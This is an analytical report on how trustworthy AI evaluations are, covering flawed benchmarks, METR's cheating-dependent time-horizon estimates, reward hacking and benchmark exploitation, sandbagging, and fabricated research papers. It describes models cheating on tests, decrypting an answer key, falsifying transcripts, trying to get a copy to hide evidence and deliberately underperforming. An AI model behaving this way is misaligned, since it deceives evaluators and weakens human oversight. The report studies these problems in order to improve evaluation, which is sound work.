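Human-made tasks can also be unreliable. After abandoning SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and experienced engineers put the number at 249. Some of the scoring programs rejected correct work, and others accepted incomplete work.

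Where test data comes from matters less than whether someone has checked the answers by a method that doesn't depend on the writer's opinion. In *LeakScale*, a program ran all four possible answers to each generated task and kept the task only if exactly one passed every hidden check and each of the others failed at least a quarter of them. No model had to judge which answer was right, so a mistake shared by models could not enter the answer key that way. This method works for code, calculations and puzzles with checkable solutions, but essays and medical advice need people with the relevant expertise to check at least a random sample.

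A test with correct answers can still be unsuitable for some purposes. The tasks in *LeakScale* were sound for measuring the effect of exposure, but they would be useless as a test of programming skill, because a model without that exposure could only guess.

### Benchmarks that don't define what they measure

An evaluator can't choose a representative sample of "reasoning" tasks without deciding what counts as reasoning. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts read the papers behind the 445 benchmarks, which had appeared at leading conferences up to 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition.

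Benchmark developers often chose questions for convenience. About 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on data that happened to be available, while 7% used only random sampling from a defined set of tasks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real difference from noise.

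Convenient test questions can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, a US mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's AIME score may therefore be weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers, even if the model has never seen the questions and every answer is correct.

The review's percentages are rough. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and whether a definition is "contested" is partly a matter of opinion. Newer benchmarks may also be better. But the share without an accepted definition is so large that the problem would remain even if the coding contained modest errors.

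## What happens when the tested system can affect the evidence?

Even a well-chosen set of tasks with correct answers gives a misleading score if the tested model can cheat. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three very different estimates of its ability from the same runs. The only difference was how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

### Three estimates from one set of runs

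METR rates coding agents by their 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. To find it, METR times people on a large set of software tasks and has the agent attempt the same tasks. Task length means the person's working time, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, and the agent may finish much sooner.

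Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, describes the calculation. METR takes the agent's average success rate on each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to these rates. A simple version of the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the time horizon and *β* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

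GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested in its usual harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR thinks prompts and task wording can also influence how often a model cheats.

| How METR counted the cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
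| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

As measures of ability, the three rules differ in what they assume the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Suppose it makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 30% and assumes that the model would have failed all four times. Counting them as successes gives 70% and assumes that it would have succeeded all four times. Leaving them out gives 50% and assumes that it would have done as well as in its honest attempts, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

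The middle estimate is also the least precise, because leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks. Such tasks were already scarce. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Beyond that length, the estimate depends on extending the curve. For example, a model that solves 80% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 8 × 4^(1/*β*) hours, which is 32 hours if *β* is 1, 128 hours if it is 0.5 and 2,048 hours if it is 0.25. The top of METR's interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

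Time horizons are uncertain even without cheating. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The human completion times used to calculate horizons can also be wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. By comparison, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changes by a factor of at least 24 depending on the rule used for cheating. That is about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months, as METR's original trend suggested.

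METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. To judge whether the model was dangerous, it relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. In its view, the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

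This evidence is indirect, and some of it came from the company being assessed, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication. But cheating usually raises benchmark scores, so unremarkable scores are some evidence against exceptional ability. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 88.0 for GPT-5.5. However, scores that high leave little room for a better model to stand out, so METR's conclusion is plausible but much less secure than it would be if the measurement had succeeded.

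METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added much longer tasks. These should reduce the need to extend the curve, but they don't settle how to count a run in which the model cheated.

### A model that recognised its test

Anthropic faced the same choice on a smaller scale in March 2026. BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Some answers have leaked into papers and blog posts, where a model can come across them by accident while searching. *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of two cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 instead guessed that it was taking a test, identified which one, then found and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic knew of no earlier documented case of a model doing this without being told which benchmark it was taking.

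*Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of the same account, reports that the model got the answers to 11 questions from benchmark materials, all in a set-up where several agents work together. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran these questions. Opus 4.6 still got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had counted all 11 as failures, the score would have been about 85.9%. It used that stricter rule in the single-agent version of the test, marking three newly flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions.

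The reruns give some idea of how a model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Anthropic also reran 11 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got five right. Together the two models answered 13 of 22 (59%) correctly, so counting all the flagged answers as failures would have understated their ability. But they scored 87% and 82% on the whole benchmark, so the flagged questions seem to have been harder for them than average, and leaving those questions out would have been too generous. This is a small sample from one benchmark, but it suggests that the best estimate lies between the scores these two rules would give.

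OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the model's decryption of the answer key as undermining the integrity of AI evaluation. This changed the score by only a quarter of a point. It matters more that a model can recognise a test without help, because such a model could also behave differently when tested.

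### Top scores without completing a task

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how high an agent could score on eight AI agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer.

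A follow-up paper in May, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), used an automated tool to look for weaknesses in ten benchmarks. The tool found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and, this time, OSWorld. It scored below 90% only on AgentBench, which combines several different kinds of task.

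The researchers built these agents to find flaws, so the results show what is possible, not how often models get their scores this way. Wang and colleagues do cite some evidence from ordinary runs. A coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' own histories. If it had failed all of those tasks instead, it would have scored about 61%. Wang and colleagues also cite METR's observation that two models from 2025, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cheated in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

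The team then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks and attacked them again. The repairs stopped almost all the original attacks, but new attacks often worked nearly as well. A single round of repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. After up to three rounds, that share was below 10% on all four, and zero on OSWorld and WebArena, which tests website use.

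Those four benchmarks already kept the agent well separated from the program that scored it. Wang and colleagues say the others need a redesign because they never had this separation and repairs to the code can't add it. Even a result of zero means only that this tool, which ran on Claude Code, found no further exploits, and a more capable model might find one.

### How much a transcript can prove

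Checking transcripts for cheating doesn't catch every case. All the BrowseComp corrections came from an improved detection system, which flagged solutions that Anthropic's original system had missed. The same happened on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, where three more cases lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

The transcript itself may also be wrong, so it does not prove on its own what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI hosting company Hugging Face, and found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Evaluators can compare a transcript with any records they kept that the agent could not change.

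A low rate of detected cheating is therefore ambiguous. A detected rate of 2% means the model cheats in 2% of runs if evaluators catch every case, but in 20% of runs if they catch only one case in ten.

METR found the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. OpenAI had avoided training the model to make its written reasoning look good. Such training would have given the model an incentive to hide its intentions. METR could become more worried if later models show much less misbehaviour, because they may have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

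METR's argument makes sense, but it is awkward for developers because a real improvement in behaviour would look the same from outside. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't separate the two explanations, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

### Models that help to test themselves

A model can also affect the evidence by doing work for its evaluators. When Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluation, the company saw a risk that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the system that measured it. Anthropic did not think this risk was significant, because it believed that models trained with its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursued consistently, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

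The second reason is partly circular. Anthropic looked for dangerous goals by running evaluations, and Opus 4.6 could have affected that search too if it helped maintain the evaluations or analyse their results. But outside groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested the model, so the search didn't rely only on Anthropic's evaluations. The first reason doesn't depend on the evaluations of Opus 4.6, but it is a general expectation about a type of model and becomes weaker as models change.

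In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for the next major version. He objects to the whole process, not just the debugging. Anthropic partly shares the concern. It expects teams to rely more on models as they improve and deadlines stay short, and it said it was developing ways to reduce the risk.

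A model can bias its own test through honest debugging, even if it has no bad goals. Suppose a model correctly solves 350 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, so it should score 70%. Because of bugs, the scoring program wrongly fails 20 correct solutions and wrongly passes 20 incorrect ones, so the score is still 70%. Staff ask the model to investigate its failures, and it correctly repairs the 20 wrongful ones, but nobody investigates the passes. The score rises to 74%, although every repair was justified. Checking a random sample of passes as well as failures would expose the problem, whoever does the debugging.

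Models also seem to lack some of the skill needed to design tests. For its November assessment, METR asked models to invent new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Yet the Berkeley team's tool, also an AI agent, was very good at finding faults in existing tests. The difference may be that anyone can check a claimed fault by running the benchmark and looking at the score, while judging whether a new test is useful takes experience. If so, evaluators can already use models to find faults in their tests, but they should be more cautious about letting models decide what to measure or grade work that has no answer key.

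### Sandbagging

A low score usually suggests that a model lacks the ability, but the model may have deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's o3 did this, writing in its reasoning that it should answer some questions incorrectly because a high score would count against it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may hold back in evaluations, and describes improvements to METR's automated monitors for catching this.

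Known cases establish that models can sandbag, but they don't show how much it has lowered published estimates of capability. A simple calculation gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose a model deliberately fails a share *q* of the tasks it could solve, whatever their length. Its chance of success becomes

(1 − *q*) / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

This equals one half when (*t*/*h*)^*β* = 1 − 2*q*. If *β* is 1, a model that throws away 20% of its successes appears to have 60% of its true time horizon, and one that throws away 40% appears to have only 20%. A model that throws away half or more succeeds less than half the time on tasks of every length, so it has no measurable horizon.

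Running the test more often doesn't correct the score of a model that consistently and deliberately underperforms. Repetition reduces random error, but the score will stay too low, and the narrow confidence interval around it will make the estimate look more trustworthy than it is.

Evaluators can also easily mistake a poor test set-up for sandbagging. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, an experimental harness more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance. The lower result with the standard harness did not mean that the model had been sandbagging. Evaluators can look for this error by trying better prompts and tools, but a model that is sandbagging may go on failing with all of them.

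One partial defence is Anthropic's practice of using the highest score from any training snapshot. Because some snapshots have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, this prevents ordinary refusals from looking like inability. It also defeats sandbagging, but only if at least one snapshot performs at its full ability.

Reading a model's reasoning can also work, as it did with o3, but it catches only a model that writes down what it is doing. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning for its evaluation.

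Evaluators may also be able to detect deliberate underperformance from the pattern of failures. A limited model that is not underperforming deliberately should solve nearly all the very short tasks and fail more often as tasks get longer. A model that deliberately fails a random 40% of the tasks it could solve would also fail about 40% of five-minute tasks, which would look odd next to its successes on hard ones. A model could avoid this inconsistency by deliberately failing only long tasks. Its results would then match those of a weaker model, and evaluators could not distinguish the two by analyzing their scores.

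## Can readers tell a false report from a true one?

Evaluators who suspect a model of cheating or sandbagging can at least examine its transcripts, but most readers see only the finished report. A false report now takes minutes to produce, and AI and human reviewers often miss faults in papers, including some they could have found in the text.

### Producing a false report

In January 2026, Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, and arXiv founder Paul Ginsparg published a test of whether language models would help people submit fraudulent or worthless papers. According to Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, the test covered 13 models and requests ranging from naive curiosity to deliberate fraud. An LLM judge rated how much each model helped.

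OpenAI's GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked only once. But when the simulated user continued the conversation with simple replies, every model helped with at least some requests, by complying fully or by giving information the user could build on. In one case, xAI's Grok-4 wrote a machine-learning paper with invented benchmark results. It described the paper as fictional, but a user could delete that description.

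Anthropic's Claude models resisted repeated requests best, while Grok and early GPT models did worst. However, Claude Code designed and ran most of the test, so this ranking needs independent confirmation. Anthropic's own, stricter test gave a similar result. Scientific American reports that Claude Opus 4.6 produced material usable for fraud about 1% of the time, compared with more than 30% for Grok-3. A model that refuses these requests offers limited protection, because a fraudster can switch to one that complies.

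*PseudoBench* (2026) gave seven research agents 200 claims, each with some supposed evidence. The claims, such as the invention of a perpetual-motion machine, broke well-established scientific principles or were untestable. Each agent had to carry out a project in support of each claim and write it up as a complete research paper. The agents almost never refused, and they took an average of 3.5 to 14 minutes per report, depending on the agent.

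GPT-5.4 graded each paper from 0 to 100 on its quality (*Q*), its alignment with the false claim (*A*) and its persuasiveness (*P*). The benchmark defines an agent's resistance as

100 − (*Q* + *A* + *P*)/3

The most resistant agent scored 27.4, far below the 70 that a well-written paper might score if it completely rejected the claim (*Q* = 90 and *A* = *P* = 0). The score is not the percentage of requests the agent refused.

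Agents preserved false claims more faithfully in physics, engineering and earth science than in mathematics or mysticism. *PseudoBench* suggests that formulas and models make a false physics claim look respectable and that there is often no quick way to refute it, whereas a calculation can expose a mathematical error. False claims about AI capabilities are probably more like the physics claims, because they come with familiar tables and metrics, and refuting them usually requires running the system.

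The agents were told to support the claims, so the benchmark measures how readily they complied, not whether the claims fooled them. GPT-5.4 rated the papers' persuasiveness and also powered six of the seven agents, so it was mostly grading its own writing. Its ratings do not show how many readers would believe the papers.

### AI reviewers and invented experiments

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether false papers could get past AI reviewers. GPT-5 wrote complete machine-learning papers without running any experiments, inventing the data and drawing figures from them. It used one of five tactics or all five together. Three older OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed each paper, and the researchers averaged their scores.

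To set a pass mark, the researchers had the same three models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. A pass mark of 7 gave an acceptance rate closest to the conference's 32%. They also tried a lower mark of 6.67, because real papers with that score or higher had at least an even chance of acceptance.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report conflicting figures for the highest acceptance rate. The abstract of the version published at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, gives 18%, while the preprint gives 82%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the published version but gives 82%. The two figures add up to 100%, so the published abstract may state the rejection rate by mistake, but that is a guess. The detailed results below come from the preprint.

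| Tactic | Accepted, pass mark 7 | Accepted, pass mark 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Favourable comparisons only | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Impressive-looking statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
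| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

If these figures are right, even the least successful tactic did about as well as real submissions. Claiming extraordinary improvements worked best. Unlike an honest researcher, who has to report whatever the experiment produced, a forger can choose the result reviewers would most like to see.

The acceptance rates depend heavily on the pass mark. An average of three whole-number scores moves in steps of one third, so the two pass marks differ by only one point from one reviewer. That difference changes the acceptance rate by 15 to 18 percentage points, which means many of the fabricated papers were borderline.

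AI reviewers sometimes flagged a problem and recommended acceptance anyway. Depending on the tactic, o3 raised an integrity concern about 26% to 51% of the fabricated papers, but it still gave a passing score to 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged. The other two models raised concerns about fewer than one paper in ten. An editor who looked only at the scores would miss many of the warnings.

The researchers then asked the reviewers to look for fabrication in a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers that drew a concern from at least one reviewer rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved, since half the papers were real.

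With these instructions, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers as suspect, but also 45% of the real ones. The other two models caught none of the fabricated papers. Suppose o3 reviewed 1,000 papers, of which 100 were fabricated. It would flag about 82 of those and about 404 of the 900 real ones, so only 17% of the flagged papers would be fabricated.

These reviewers were old models with no tools, and newer ones may do better. But in another study, AI reviewers missed over 85% of the fabrications that FabScore detected. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether several automatic reviewers notice when a paper's results, interpretations and claims don't fit together. These flaws had no significant effect on the reviews, even though they were visible in the papers, unlike a plausible invented number, which a reviewer can't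 be expected to recognise.

### What code and logs add

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, compared what an AI auditor could find in a paper alone with what it could find when it also had the code and logs. They examined papers from two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults:

- bad benchmark choice, such as picking easy tests
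- data leakage, where test data influence training
- metric misuse, where the paper reports whichever measure looks best
- selective reporting, in this case of the method that scored best on the test data.

The systems worked on an invented puzzle, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so they could not have memorised the answers. Some faults appeared without prompting. The preprint *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports that The AI Scientist v2 chose benchmarks from the easiest of five levels 18% of the time when it had no information about earlier scores, and 47% when it could see each benchmark's best known score.

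To test for selective reporting, the researchers gave the AI Scientist v2 five candidate projects and reversed their test scores, so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The system chose that project in 49% of trials, although it had never done so before the reversal.

The test for data leakage shows how little a reader can learn from a good score. The researchers secretly made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so a system that had learned the true rule would score about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented dataset, rather than looking at the test answers, and its papers sometimes failed to disclose this. The researchers knew that 100% was suspicious because they had planted the errors, but an ordinary reader would have seen only an excellent result.

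The preprint tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor on 200 projects for each fault. Half of those projects had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with code and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Bad benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
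| Average | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The published version adds a fifth fault, undisclosed changes to the dataset. In that version, overall accuracy is 53.7% from the paper alone and 81.5% with code and logs.

The result for data leakage may exaggerate how much the extra files help. The systems did not leak data on their own, so the researchers created examples by changing the code and logs of existing projects. The preprint doesn't mention changing the papers to match. If the papers stayed the same, no one could have found the leak by reading them. A real leak would usually raise the reported score, which might make a careful reader suspicious. But bad benchmark choice and selective reporting occurred naturally, and the auditor still did little better than guessing when it had only the paper.

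The auditor was told which fault to look for and given written rules for recognising it, which also made its job easier than real reviewing. Luo and colleagues therefore caution against treating it as a general-purpose auditor. A different model might also give different verdicts, as happened when a judge model from a second company regraded papers from *Into the Unknown*.

Even when the auditor has the code and logs, most of its warnings could be false in practice. Averaged over the four faults in the preprint, it flagged 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 papers were faulty, it would flag 78 of them and 270 sound papers, so only 22% of the flagged papers would be faulty. About 3% of the papers it passed would also be faulty. This is accurate enough to decide which papers people should examine first, but not to reject a paper. If the auditor had only the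 paper, about 10.5% of the flagged papers would be faulty, barely more than the 10% among all papers.

### Human reviewers

Human reviewers also miss false statements, including some they could check in a minute. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. GPTZero, an AI-detection company, had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers for citations it couldn't trace, and its staff had checked each suspicious one. The invented citations appeared in 53 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned. Three to five experts had reviewed each of these papers before it was accepted.

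*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three other conferences, all in computational linguistics, in 2024 and 2025. Half were from the most recent, EMNLP 2025. ACL found over 100 more among the papers it had accepted for 2026. Its reviewers had already caught many others, which led to rejections.

We can't work out from these counts what share of invented citations reviewers catch, because the first two studies looked only at published or accepted papers. An invented citation shows that nobody properly checked the bibliography, which is a reason to examine the rest of the paper more closely. It doesn't prove that the results are invented, because a researcher may have run sound experiments and then used a chatbot to compile the references.

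*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* notes that NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not every line. Reviewers' overall judgements are also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

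AI makes papers easier to write, which could make reviewers even less careful. Liu and colleagues model this as a game between authors and reviewers, where *x* is the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted and *y* is the share of reviews that rely on superficial signs of quality. An author's gain from writing for acceptance is *α* + *βy*, and a reviewer's gain from superficial reviewing is *γ* + *κx*. If *α* and *γ* are negative but *α* + *β* and *γ* + *κ* are positive, authors benefit from writing for acceptance only when enough reviews are superficial, and vice versa.

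The field can then settle into either careful or superficial reviewing, depending on where it starts. Once superficial reviewing is the norm, careful reviewers do more work for little reward, and authors who take on risky questions are less likely to be published. This warning is theoretical because the model uses illustrative numbers, not estimates from real conferences.

### Experts judging work on their own questions

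Readers who have spent months on a question can better judge a paper about it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* uses such readers in a "shadow evaluation". The researchers give an agent the central question of a good but unpublished paper, and the paper's human authors grade the agent's version as they would a conference submission. The findings aren't public, so the agent can't have memorised them and can't look them up.

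The study did this for two questions, one about the personas that language models can adopt and one about how to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a model expects. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The human authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well, but the study identifies five ways in which they failed as researchers:

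- They misjudged what a publishable result requires and relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.
- They did not start again when an approach failed. One agent rejected all six of its ideas within 14 hours and never found a new one, despite having more than 100 hours left.
- They managed their resources badly, leaving more than half of the budget for model use unspent.
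- They lost track of instructions, including the page limit.

The experts could see some of these failures in the papers themselves. One agent had tested a few possible warning signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the human version, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The reviews are evidence that experts can recognise weak research, but the study found no misrepresented results in either paper, so they did not test whether experts can recognise invented data.

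AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the experts. The agent's own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in any round of revision, although it was more lenient than the experts and mixed the most serious problems with minor ones. This seems to contradict *BadScientist*, where AI reviewers accepted many worthless papers, but the two studies used different reviewing models and different kinds of papers. These agents reported disappointing results, while GPT-5 in *BadScientist* was free to invent impressive ones. We also can't tell how well the AI reviewers distinguish good papers from bad, because both of the agents' papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

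The sample was small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design or interpretation. Most of the same failures appeared when the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model.

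### What reading alone can establish

Readers can tell that a report is wrong if it cites a paper that doesn't exist, draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from its results, or gives an impossible number. For example, each task in a 500-task benchmark is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a single run can score 80.8% or 81.0% but not 80.84%. Anthropic's score of 80.84% for Claude Opus 4.6 is possible only because it is an average over 25 trials, where 10,105 successes in 12,500 attempts would give exactly that score.

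Passing this check is no evidence that the score is real. The possible scores are so close together that they include every value with two decimal places, so an invented score would also pass.

Readers can't tell from a paper alone whether the experiment it describes took place. Suppose one team runs an experiment, and another invents the same numbers and writes the same paper. Because the papers are identical, even a perfect reviewer would need evidence from outside them to find out which team ran the experiment.

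## What can be caught by tracing numbers and rerunning experiments?

An AI agent usually leaves behind evidence that isn't in its paper, such as result files, code and a transcript. A checker can use these to trace a reported number to its source or rerun the experiment. Tests that need only the paper take less work, and psychologists have run them by computer for years.

### Consistency tests

The GRIM test detects impossible means. The mean of 20 whole-number ratings must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05, so a reported mean of 3.47 can't be right. With 100 or more ratings, every mean with two decimal places is possible, so the test can't detect any errors.

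A program called statcheck recomputes p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) explains that statcheck searches a paper for a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and its p-value, then recalculates the p-value from the other two. If a paper gives *t*(28) = 2.20 and *p* = 0.01, statcheck flags the result, because *p* should be about 0.036. Psychologists ran it on about 250,000 p-values and found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers.

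But statcheck makes many errors. In a 2017 postscript to *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, Schmidt (2016) calculated from the developers' data that it had flagged 48 of 1,120 tests, 29 of them (60%) correctly, and had missed about 27 other inconsistent tests. It therefore caught about 52% of the inconsistent tests. It did not recognise 435 of the tests. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) adds that the program can't read most results in tables.

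Such a program can check little in AI reports, since few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistical tests. Consistency tests also won't catch a careful forger who generates fake data with code and analyses them normally, because the reported means and p-values will agree with each other.

### Tracing a number to its source

The public data from *Into the Unknown* include the agents' working folders as well as their 135 papers. In October 2026, Alfaqeeh and colleagues used these folders to test a checker that matches each number in a paper with a result the agent saved. The checker follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so it always gives the same answer. It works in four steps:

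1. **Collect the claims.** The checker extracts every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, together with the words around it. For a number in a table, it takes the row label, column heading and caption. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and numbers with only one significant digit.
2. **Find the value.** It searches the agent's result files and logs for values that round to the reported one, so 8.04% matches 0.0804. It ignores code, notes and the paper itself, because a number that the agent typed is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
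3. **Compare the words.** It scores how well the label of each matching entry fits the words around the claim.
4. **Try decoys.** It repeats the search with up to ten nearby values. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If a wrong value scores as well as the reported one, the match could be a coincidence.

The score in the third step is

shared words / √(words in either text × words around the claim)

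If nine words surround the claim and three of them are among the four words in the entry's label, there are ten different words in total and the score is 3/√(10 × 9), or 0.32. The checker certifies a claim if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score.

One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The agent's files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

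To test the checker, human annotators examined claims from 18 papers without seeing its verdicts. They judged 211 of the claims to be real results rather than settings or extraction errors.

| Annotators' judgement | Certified | Not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable to the right result | 78 | 80 | 158 |
| Unsupported | 7 | 46 | 53 |
| Total | 85 | 126 | 211 |

About 92% of the certified claims were traceable, so certification is good evidence that a number came from the result the paper describes. A missing certificate is much weaker evidence that a number is untraceable, because most of the uncertified claims were traceable too. After adjusting for the sample, which deliberately included extra certified claims, the checker certifies only about 23% of claims. It often misses a traceable number because a sentence reports several results or the files contain many similar values.

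Checking only that a number appears somewhere in the files misses most unsupported numbers. This check accepted 87% of them in one of the study's two samples and 95% in the other.

### Misattributed or invented?

The annotators found 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers in the agent's files, but there the numbers described a different result from the one the paper reported. Adjusted for sampling, the share is 81%. In some cases the paper reported a standard deviation as a mean, or one run's result as the average of several. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that most unsupported numbers in this benchmark are misattributed rather than invented.

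The 81% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an invented number can also match something in the files by chance. When the researchers added 7 to the last digit of reported numbers, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the agent's files. An invented number would therefore often count as misattributed. For instance, one paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was a running time in seconds.

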